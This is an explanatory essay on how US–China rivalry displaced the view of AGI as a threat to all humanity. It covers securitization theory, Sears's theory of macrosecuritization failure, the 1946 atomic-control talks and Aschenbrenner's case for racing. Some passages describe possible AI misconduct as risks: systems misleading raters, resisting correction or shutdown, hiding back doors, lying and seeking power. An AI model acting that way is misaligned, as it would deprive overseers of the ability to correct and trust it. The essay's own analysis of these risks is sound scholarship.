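# How US–China rivalry displaced the shared-threat view of artificial general intelligence

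## What does it mean to treat AGI as a security threat, and a threat to whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build it. In 2023, scientists, company heads and some governments described such systems as a possible danger to all of humanity. From 2024, the leading view in Washington was that the danger was China building AGI first. These two views differ on what the threat is and who needs protection from it. Political scientists describe this kind of disagreement in the terms of securitization theory.

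### The technical terms

Definitions of AGI vary, which affects arguments about how near it is. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that definition and still fail at things any adult can do. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or "SI", as a name for AI in general, so a speaker who uses the term could mean either.

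Alignment, in technical use, means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its designers or users intend. This is hard because engineers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than by writing out the systems' aims, and the score only approximates what the engineers want. A system trained on human ratings, for instance, may learn to produce answers that raters like, including wrong answers that sound right. This mismatch is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot but more serious in a system that can act for long periods without supervision.

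Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Even without malice or consciousness, a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist the people trying to fix it, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running. Researchers dispute how likely loss of control is. If the reasoning holds, it applies to AI built in China as much as to AI built in the United States. The shared-threat framing, the claim that advanced AI endangers humanity whoever builds it, is based on this reasoning. The rivalry framing is the claim that the main danger of advanced AI is that a rival state, usually China, gets it first.

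### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization theory began with a 1989 working paper by Ole Wæver, then at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen. According to Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory*, Wæver wanted to challenge the assumptions that threats exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that saying certain sentences is itself an action, as when saying "I do" at a wedding changes the speaker's legal position. Wæver held that "security" works similarly when a state's representative says it. The official moves a matter into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means are needed to block the danger.

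Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full model in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. A securitizing actor, such as a minister, a lobby or a pressure group, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The thing to be protected, called the referent object, is often a state but can also be a nation, an economy or a way of life. The actor argues that ordinary politics is too slow or too weak for the danger and that extraordinary measures are needed, such as secrecy, emergency powers or war. These claims are only a securitizing move, which succeeds when the relevant audience accepts both the description of the threat and the case for extraordinary measures. Many moves fail because the speaker lacks standing or the moment is wrong.

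Securitization can succeed on a false claim. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors never found. Scholars who use the theory mostly leave aside whether a threat is real and study how people come to treat it as one. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, gives the example of Tony Blair, who never won the British public's moral support for the war but did obtain a formal mandate from Parliament. He could not have done without the mandate, but he could do without the public's support. For AGI, this means that an opinion poll is evidence of moral support and an act of Congress is evidence of a formal mandate.

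Acceptance is also the weakest part of the theory. The 1998 book requires only that a claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that nobody has settled how to detect this. A policy change can serve as evidence, but policies change gradually. According to Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), scholars also disagree over whether the measures must actually follow or whether it is enough that the public would now tolerate them. If public tolerance is enough, a series of alarmed speeches about AGI to a receptive audience might count as securitization even if no emergency measures followed.

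The theory's founders were wary of securitization because they thought it narrowed debate and strengthened whoever held power. They generally preferred desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining. The scheme is therefore not an argument for the shared-threat framing over the rivalry framing, since both are calls for exceptional treatment of AI.

### When the thing under threat is larger than a state

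Most cases in the early literature concerned states and nations, for which a threat and an audience are easy to find. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) introduced the term macrosecuritization for securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. They had in mind broad claims that organize many smaller ones. During the Cold War, for example, governments could present a local insurgency or a border dispute as a front in a worldwide struggle.

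Vuori lists the four candidates that Buzan and Wæver proposed: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "war on terror". He also sets out their four kinds of universal claim, in which speakers defend an ideology they think best for everyone, the superior rights of a particular group, the existing international order, or the physical survival of people or the planet. A warning that uncontrolled AGI could kill everyone is of the last kind, like warnings about nuclear war. A warning that the free world must build AGI first, for the good of all, is a claim about the best ideology. Speakers giving either warning can sincerely invoke "humanity", so the word doesn't reliably show which framing they are using.

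Claims about national and global threats also differ in their effects. Most legal systems have rules for a national emergency, and declaring one gives officials new powers. Declaring a global emergency usually does not. Vuori gives the example of international climate-emergency declarations, which stress the gravity of a threat without automatically giving anyone new powers. Someone who persuades the world that AGI endangers humanity still has to get each government to act.

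### One sentence, read twice

The sentence "AGI threatens our survival, and we must do whatever it takes" has the form of a securitizing move, and its meaning depends almost entirely on who "our" refers to.

| | "Our" means humanity | "Our" means the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | An AGI system outside human control, whoever built it | A rival state, usually China, that has AGI first |
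| The audience | Every government whose firms could build AGI, above all Washington and Beijing | The president, Congress, American voters, allies |
| The measures | A moratorium, a joint international project, mutual limits with inspection | Faster development, export controls, secrecy, military use |
| Slowing down at home | Part of the protection | Part of the danger |

Export controls, the US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools, make sense in the right-hand column because they widen the US lead. In the left-hand column a lead has no value in itself, because the aim is that no one builds a system people cannot control. The columns also conflict over inspection, since a mutual limit requires each side to see some of the work in the other's laboratories, while a national programme has strong reasons to keep the other side out. Protecting a model's weights,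 the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft makes sense in either column, since theft can erase a lead and also puts another copy of the model beyond its makers' supervision.

Deogin (2024) draws much the same contrast for AGI in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay attacking the case for an American lead made by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Deogin's sharpest point is that once a government's officials believe the state's survival depends on AGI supremacy, they will race even if no real competitor exists, and will find it hard to slow down later. Much of the argument depends on the claim that slowing down will be hard, which the essay supports mainly by analogy with earlier security issues. The essay is also advocacy, and Deogin admits to writing it quickly and somewhat crudely. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) is a more scholarly source on what a humanity-wide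 policy would require. It names humankind as the referent object, the thing to be secured, and mutual restraint and resilience as the means of protecting it. Sears later developed a theory of why security claims made on behalf of humankind usually lose to national ones.

The referent object and the threat can vary separately, and the table leaves out the important case where the referent object is one country but the threat is uncontrolled AGI. An American official who cares only about the United States may still conclude that an AGI nobody controls, even an American one, is the thing most likely to destroy it. That official would have selfish reasons to want domestic safety rules, and perhaps an agreement with China. Deogin briefly allows for this by making an exception for cases where people see AGI itself as the threat.

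Making humanity the referent object also raises problems. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a commentary on Sears, object that "humanity" hides large inequalities in who produces extreme risks and who suffers from them. They also fear that powerful states or experts could claim to speak for humanity, present their own interests as everyone's, and claim emergency powers on that basis. The objection does not bear on whether the physical danger is real, but it matters in practice for AGI because a government that distrusts Washington may see a call for global limits as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

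### The starting point in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as leading academic researchers. The statement describes an existential threat and, in effect, a referent object, the human species. It proposes no extraordinary measure, so a reader could agree with all of it without concluding that anyone should stop doing anything.

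Governments took up the subject in the same year. Hobson and Corry note that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, had discussed existential risks with the leaders of AI companies, and in November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. There the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", mentioned problems of control and alignment with human intent, and agreed that many of the risks were best addressed through international cooperation. They did not mention extinction or AGI, and they made no binding commitments, stating only that they intended to keep talking and support research.

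*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes the language of threat from the language of risk. In the language of threat, a speaker describes direct harm to something valued and justifies exceptional measures. In the language of risk, a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions, such as safety margins and monitoring. Ordinary politics involves neither, only trade-offs against other goods. The paper codes 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press. Technical and scientific groups leaned towards presenting AI as a danger to humanity, while government texts were split between threat and risk, largely according to which body had issued them. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the Bletchley summit opened, was mostly in the language of risk.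 Its most common codes were "risk" (42 percent) and "regulation" (20 percent), and the paper identifies national security as what the order sought to protect. Twenty-five selected texts from one country cannot establish proportions, but the finding agrees with a plain reading of the Bletchley text. In 2023 the idea of a shared threat had eminent advocates and polite official recognition, but no great power had accepted it as grounds for emergency action, so any later decline started from a modest level of support.

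### Three claims inside "crowding out"

People who say that rivalry with China crowded out the shared threat mean that it took attention, policy or vocabulary that the shared threat would otherwise have had. This is a stronger claim than saying that both were present and one was more prominent. Securitization theory has related terms for how an issue can lose its security status. Vuori cites Lene Hansen's account, which includes "replacement", when another issue takes its place, and "silencing", when those at risk drop out of the discussion. Neither term distinguishes between losses of attention, policy and vocabulary, and each loss needs its own evidence.

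The simplest claim is that politicians, officials and journalists mention the shared threat less. Researchers can test this by counting mentions in speeches, hearings and articles, as long as they count absolute numbers as well as shares. If mentions of extinction hold steady while mentions of China triple, extinction's share falls even though it is mentioned as often as before. In a two-hour hearing or a president's annual address, however, time is limited, so more discussion of China can leave less time for extinction.

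The shared-threat view may also produce less policy. Vuori reports that descriptions of the climate threat grew more apocalyptic while the measures proposed stayed largely within regular politics. That gap can be explained without a rival framing. A lack of strong AI safety law after 2023 is therefore weak evidence by itself that rivalry displaced the shared-threat view. Better evidence would be a measure that had support and that officials then dropped or blocked, citing competition with China.

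The remaining possibility is that the words survive but their meaning changes. In Vuori's account, China's government had long treated unrest in Xinjiang as counter-revolution and separatism, then reclassified it as terrorism after September 2001, using a global vocabulary that Washington had made respectable. "AI safety" could change in the same way, from protecting people against a system to protecting an American system against Chinese theft. Counting uses of the term would show no decline, so detecting the change requires asking of each use the questions in E-International Relations' introductory text *Securitisation Theory*: "Security for whom? Security from what? And security by whom?"

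## Why might warnings about all of humanity lose to warnings about a rival?

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, developed a theory of why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity, an outcome he called macrosecuritization failure. According to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) in *Global Policy*, he defended his dissertation on the theory in October 2022 and died in a fire in Montreal the following March. The extinction statement of May 2023 and the Bletchley summit came after his death.

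### How the theory works

Sears's definition of failure, which Deogin quotes, requires that someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue describe it as an existential threat to humanity and offer a way to survive it through extraordinary action, and that states then do too little to remove the danger. The definition therefore excludes cases where nobody with standing has given the warning. Read strictly, it also excludes warnings that offer no remedy, which makes the 2023 statement a doubtful case.

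No world body has both the authority to declare an emergency for humanity and the means to act on it, so Sears argued that the great powers decide the matter between them. They are both the audience for the warning and the only actors able to carry out the measures. By "great power" he meant a state whose capabilities could destroy humanity. In a separate paper he compared eight states on that standard across nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that only the United States, Russia and China met it. A warning can therefore persuade most governments and still fail because one of these three is not persuaded.

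In each capital, an account of the danger as a threat to all humanity, which supports mutual restraint, competes with a national account, which supports building strength against a rival. Sears named three conditions that decide which account prevails. The first is the distribution of power, which favours the national account when it is unstable, because a state that fears being overtaken sees inaction as dangerous. The second is the influence of domestic groups, since scientists, armed services and companies compete for the attention of the same officials and some get more of it than others. The third is what leaders themselves believe about the threat. Where these conditions favour the national account among the great powers, fear of the other state outweighs fear of the common danger.

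A warning about humanity can also lose even when most of the people who hear it believe it, because consensus needs every great power. A single government that puts its own security first can prevent consensus, and its refusal gives the others a good reason to refuse too.

### Ten cases

Deogin lists the ten cases that Sears compared. Four count as successes or partial successes: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the prediction that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet and ruin harvests). The other six are international control of atomic energy, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. In those, great powers never agreed that the threat to humanity took precedence, and the national account prevailed. Sears studied three cases in depth: atomic energy from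 1942 to 1946, the treaty against biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 until he wrote.

Four of the ten cases show that such warnings can succeed, but the success rate depends on how the cases are chosen and coded. In a tribute, *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, questioned some of the coding. Sears counted the biological weapons treaty as a success, although the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield also thought that the limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which Sears's list leaves out, were an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Recoding the treaty as a failure would lower the rate to three in ten, and adding the missile limits to the original list would raise it to five in eleven. The cases also overlap, since four of them concern nuclear weapons.

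Those four nuclear cases are the most useful because they involve the same weapon but different outcomes. States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, in the middle of the Cold War. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons would forgo them while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. International control and prohibition, which both failed, would have required the great powers to give up their own weapons or programmes. Rivalry was present when the treaty succeeded, so rivalry alone cannot explain the difference. How much the strongest states had to give up explains it at least as well. Sears's theory can allow for this, since interests are among his conditions, but the contest between two narratives then explains less of the result.

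### Atomic energy in 1946

International control of atomic energy started with better odds than most such causes. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had shown the danger, and only one country had the weapon. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even a world government, according to *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, an author's summary of a study of the bomb's history. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union agreed to it in December. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, asked the commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments.

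The American plan began with a board of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The board concluded that inspectors could not police national atomic industries, because the plants that make fuel for reactors can also make explosive for bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed instead that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if a government seized the ones on its soil, the others would be alerted and would have plants of their own to fall back on. Once the scheme was complete, no state would have a lead. At this stage the plan aimed to protect humanity, and its measures suited that aim, although the report left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

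President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch added demands that violators face certain punishment and that no permanent member of the UN Security Council be able to use its veto to protect them. He also specified that the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

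In this dispute over who should go first, national security replaced the security of humankind. Both governments still talked about sparing the world, and both proposals would, on paper, have eliminated atomic bombs everywhere, but each put the risk of the transition on the other side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. In July Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. American forces tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that month, and on 1 August Truman signed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic information even with Britain. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan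 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Soviet leaders may never have held a shared-threat view for rivalry to replace. Stalin had set up a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* describes Truman as "only half persuaded" of international control and Stalin as apparently never having considered it. Dean Acheson, the American diplomat behind the original report, later complained that Baruch's talk of punishment added nothing and made a Soviet refusal almost certain. He may have been right about the tactics, but a more generous offer would probably have failed too if Stalin wanted the bomb regardless.

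All three of Sears's conditions favoured failure. The American monopoly was bound to end, so the distribution of power was unstable. People who thought in terms of national security "outmanoeuvred", in Deogin's word, the scientists who wanted international control, and neither leader put the common danger first. The case fits the theory well, but this is weak confirmation because Sears also used the case to develop the theory. Nor can the case show which condition mattered most.

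### Other explanations of the same failure

The study behind that summary, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), builds on Sears but puts more weight on timing. It draws on the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology becomes harder to control as its dangers become clearer. In 1945 people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity. By the time most accepted that it did, social arrangements had formed around it that made it hard to remove.

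The study's other argument concerns nuclear deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. People widely believe that deterrence makes major wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. The chance of failure in any given year looks small, so each generation gets most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to the next. Surveys from the Cold War and since support part of this. Many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seemed distant and beyond their control. This account explains better than rivalry alone why the arsenals outlasted the Cold War. If rivalry were the main obstacle to abolishing them, the 1990s should have been the time to do it.

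In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) attribute resistance to warnings about all of humanity to how modern states think about time. Sovereign states depend on the idea of a future without a fixed end, so a warning that the bomb could end humanity attacks the state system, whether or not the speaker intends it to. Policymakers respond by "eternalizing" the danger, or treating it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this habit in the atomic energy talks of the 1940s. In practice, it is difficult to distinguish from ordinary reluctance to give up power, because a diplomat with either motive would prefer managing the bomb to abolishing it.

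They also think no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded, while Sears counts the attempts concerning proliferation and nuclear winter as at least partial successes. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Treaties have limited the number of nuclear states, but the weapons that could destroy civilization still exist.

In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, an undated working paper, Lewis-Jones argues that the warning about humanity loses to another security claim that is just as absolute. Nuclear deterrence also rests on a threat to existence, in this case the state's, and it needs an enemy to deter. Officials rarely have to argue for it any more, because the arsenals, alliances and command systems are already in place. This protects deterrence, since opponents have no recent argument to rebut. Lewis-Jones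 also quotes Buzan and Wæver's observation that claims on behalf of the whole world have "rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", meaning claims on behalf of states and similar groups. Lewis-Jones attributes this partly to the lack of any authority above the state, and proposes that a world body, probably the UN Security Council, hold all thermonuclear weapons, but admits that the proposal's prospects are marginal.

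A 2025 article by the same scholar, *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, concludes that humanity's survival will become a policy goal only when states see it as part of their own national interest. This should be possible, because a nuclear war would destroy states along with everyone else. The article cites a series of wargames about a US–China conflict over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Deogin is less hopeful about combining humanity's survival with the national interest, because the measures for each usually conflict.

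Hobson and Corry doubt that the idea of security can be scaled up. Its modern form developed around national sovereignty and a division between "us" and "them", and applying it to the whole planet may carry over national habits. They ask whether global dangers have made national security obsolete or whether people only wish they had. Their worry about powerful interests "posing as humanity" fits 1946 closely. Baruch's proposed authority, without a veto, would have answered to a United Nations in which the United States could usually count on a majority, as the vote in December showed. Soviet officials could believe the warnings about the bomb and still suspect that "humanity" meant Washington. Distrust of the speaker would explain the Soviet refusal better than the American one, since the United States had no reason to suspect its own plan and still declined to disarm first.

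### Predictions for AGI

In 2022, Sears had already classed AI as a case where such warnings failed. Governments had not yet formally recognized the extinction warnings, so events since then are a new test of his theory. If the theory is right, the warnings should keep losing for as long as Washington and Beijing fear each other more than they fear the technology. Governments might still sign statements that require nothing of them. They might also agree on rules that mainly bind others, such as rules to keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists or smaller states, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the bomb. But in any talks about limiting their own most advanced systems, each side should ask the other to go first and object to inspection, as happened in 1946.

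The nuclear comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect. A bomb does nothing until its owner uses it, and a second arsenal can deter the first. An AGI outside human control would endanger the people who built it, and owning another AGI would not obviously protect them. A government that believed this could not expect to protect itself by acting alone, so the third of Sears's conditions, leaders' beliefs, would favour restraint. The comparison may be too hopeful in another respect. Everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, whereas researchers still dispute how likely loss of control is, so the Collingridge dilemma is worse for AGI. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in* tentatively extends its argument to AI along these lines. If keeping AI systems aligned turns out to be a long and untidy process, each further step may look safe enough to take even though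 the accumulated risk is high.

A burdensome agreement between the United States and China to limit their own most advanced AI, with inspection, would be the strongest evidence against Sears's theory if they reached it while their rivalry stayed as intense as before. Researchers would have to measure that rivalry separately, through indicators such as military spending, tariffs and export controls. Otherwise a defender of the theory could explain any agreement by saying that the rivalry must have eased. If relations improved markedly and the two governments still accepted no limits, rivalry would look less important, and lock-in or the habit of "eternalizing" more so. Under Sears's definition, a response must be sufficient to reduce the danger, so a joint declaration or a telephone hotline would not settle the matter. The US–China talks on superintelligence due by November 2026 will test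 the theory only if they get as far as limits.

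## How does the argument for racing to AGI work?

*Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is the fullest statement of the national account of AGI, in which a state is the thing that needs protecting. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people. According to Lawfare, he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis. This gave him a financial interest in being believed, but it has no bearing on whether his reasoning is sound.

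### The argument, step by step

Aschenbrenner makes the case mainly in two chapters, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *The Project*. Reduced to premises, it runs as follows.

1. AGI is near. AI could do the work of researchers and engineers by about 2027, and by automating AI research it could produce superintelligence soon afterwards.
2. Superintelligence gives a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.
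3. China will compete for superintelligence and could get there first.
4. A Chinese lead would be intolerable, because the Communist Party could make its rule permanent at home and impose its will abroad.
5. Private companies cannot keep such a technology safe from spies or be trusted to command it.

Therefore the United States must reach superintelligence first, with a comfortable margin, through a state-backed project.

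Aschenbrenner expected Washington to recognize this around 2026 or 2027. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not insist on nationalization, and thought the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer to leave its adversaries alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted limits on building their own.

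### Where loss of control fits

Aschenbrenner acknowledges the shared threat. In *Superalignment*, a chapter that draws on his work at OpenAI, he writes that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people. Current methods depend on human ratings, but a rater cannot tell whether a million lines of code in a language that an AI system invented hide a back door. A system that learns by trial and error to make money might also learn to lie and seek power, because both can be profitable. At the extreme, he imagines something like a robot rebellion.

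Even so, he calls misaligned superintelligence "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about the new means of mass killing that AI would help people invent. He thinks alignment is solvable: engineers could use improved versions of current methods to align systems slightly more capable than themselves, then use those systems to align their successors. But he fears having to do this quickly. If automated research took AI from human level to far beyond it in under a year, the old methods would stop working before anyone had replaced them, and the first serious failure might be catastrophic.

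Aschenbrenner argues that winning the race is a safety measure, because speed makes loss of control more likely and a close rival makes it hard to slow down. A leader two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power to alignment research. He expects that a leader only two months ahead would race on without doing either. Retellings can easily leave out this concern for safety. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a forum post by an opponent, describes the version that American AI companies and the Trump administration later promoted, in which the winner gains global dominance and an American loss hands the world to Beijing.

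### What the premises assume

The date Aschenbrenner gave for AGI, 2027, has not arrived, so his forecast is still open. The argument for racing also depends on a short step from AGI to superintelligence, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up and diplomats time to negotiate. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford researcher who wrote *Against Aschenbrenner* under the name Deogin, points out that if AGI costs as much as Aschenbrenner thinks, perhaps only a government that believes its survival is at stake will pay for it. If so, AGI could be much further off without the race.

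Aschenbrenner's main illustration of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks billions of automated scientists could open a gap that wide within a few years, and could even overcome nuclear deterrence by locating submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and mass-producing interceptors.

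In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) identify two conditions this premise requires. Military power must leap suddenly, because a gradual rise would let other states keep up with projects of their own. Superintelligence must also take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. The sudden leap is the harder condition to meet, since the drones and interceptors would have to be built first. Aschenbrenner himself allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead, and rivals would see much of that coming. He answers that superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces before any factory had to deliver weapons. This is possible, but he offers little support for it.

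His claim about China is conditional. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as comparable, at best, to those of second-tier American laboratories, and he expected a serious effort "if and when" the Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI. He thought China could then catch up because it could already make adequate chips, had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and could steal American algorithms. These reasons concern China's ability to compete. He openly assumes that it will want to, which needs separate evidence. If theft is China's quickest way to compete, American progress also produces the algorithms it would steal.

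The fear of a Chinese lead is that superintelligence would protect a dictator from the coups and rebellions that threatened past ones. Robotic soldiers would obey perfectly, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty. Preferring an American superintelligence for this reason assumes that American checks and balances would survive it. Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private laboratory might be able to overthrow the government, and he relies on the courts, the constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders to restrain the state. But a government with an army of obedient machines would not need those generals, which is what worries him about China. Katzke and Futerman make this one of their main objections, and add that a project built quickly and in secret would be accountable to almost nobody.

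The case for a state-backed project depends mostly on the threat of espionage. Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could withstand Chinese intelligence services without government vetting, monitoring and physical protection. He also wants a public chain of command. Both points support government control, but they don't establish a need to race, because someone who wanted to slow AGI down could accept them too. Government control alone would not make the work safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from a scenario in which the US government takes over AGI development and identifies seven safety features the project would need.

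Some people who share Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes reject this step. *Alarms sound over a ‘Manhattan Project’ for superintelligent AI* (Nusca, 2025) reports that Eric Schmidt (former head of Google), Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) and Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety) oppose a government-backed push for AGI on the Manhattan Project model. Their proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes it as a situation in which each power could attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, and the threat would deter both from trying to dominate.

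### If nobody can control it

All five premises assume that whoever builds superintelligence would control it. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people could not meaningfully control a system that outstrips them in speed and sophistication, so AGI would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it", and the only winner of the race would be the AI. If so, no state would get the decisive advantage, and a lead would be useful only because it gave the leader time to stop. Washington would still have reason to keep Beijing from building the system, but it would have the same reason to stop its own laboratories from building it.

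No one has shown enough to justify Aguirre's confidence or Aschenbrenner's belief that alignment is solvable. For a government unsure which of them is right, the choice depends on probabilities. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which Washington is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20 percent chance that China will build the system if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, accepting a 10 percent chance of a disaster that threatens everyone.

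The answer in this example can easily change. If the estimated chance of losing control rose to 30 percent, the same selfish government would hold back, even though it would still be more likely than not to keep control. It would also hold back if building superintelligence carried a one-in-eight chance of a war with China that it considered as disastrous as losing control, because its total risk from going ahead would be about 21 percent. The figure for China could also change, since Beijing has less reason to build if it believes that Washington has stopped.

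### The essay as a call to national security

Futerman reads *Situational Awareness* as a securitizing move on behalf of a nation. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", he found that only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three referred to a race with China. He grants that Aschenbrenner sincerely hopes to benefit everyone by defending "the free world", but thinks that defending it amounts in practice to protecting national security, as it often did in the Cold War.

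Word counts are a rough guide, since a chapter can describe a robot rebellion without mentioning humanity. Futerman's objection to how Aschenbrenner handles the alternatives to racing is stronger. He finds the reasoning circular because Aschenbrenner uses national security to rule out a pause, then uses the impossibility of a pause to justify treating AGI as a national security matter. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Aschenbrenner also gives a separate reason for distrusting treaties. But he spends only a few paragraphs on it and never examines a moratorium or a joint international project in any detail.

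Aschenbrenner says he is mainly describing what will happen, whether anyone likes it or not. Futerman replies that telling influential people a national project is inevitable makes one more likely. Expert communities have shaped such choices before, and he thinks people who work on AI safety have enough money and government contacts to do so again. He is particularly uneasy that Aschenbrenner compares his own circle to Leo Szilard, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, physicists who helped bring about the nuclear age. Szilard and Oppenheimer later tried and failed to limit the danger.

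Futerman warns that officials would find it hard to slow down later, and this applies to any plan to use a lead in the race to work on safety. He cites as a precedent the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb programme had failed.

Futerman's case for the alternative is weaker. He relies on Sears's finding that warnings of threats to humanity fail when accounts centered on national security prevail. But Sears's definition of failure already includes an inadequate response to the danger, so the finding is less evidence than it seems about whether national measures can work. Even if national measures had a poor record, that would not show that great powers will accept anything else, and Futerman admits he has not made a full case that they would.

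### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. But they argue that, on these assumptions, a race threatens the survival of the states that take part.

Suppose China's leaders believe that an American superintelligence would cancel their nuclear deterrent. They would have to act before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. American advocates of a lead have given them grounds for worry, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for Washington to avoid a serious risk of war:

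- China might not realize what is at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to.
- The United States might hide its progress, but energy use, construction and supply chains would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win, but that would mean the race was very close, and the safety margin would be gone.

Espionage makes matters worse whether it succeeds or fails. If China can steal the research, it can keep pace with little effort, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, but they think a desperate government might still gamble that it could keep the war limited. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to military conflict. Because players risk nothing, the game shows that the danger is plausible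 but is weak evidence of how likely it is. Aschenbrenner also acknowledges the danger, and expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous".

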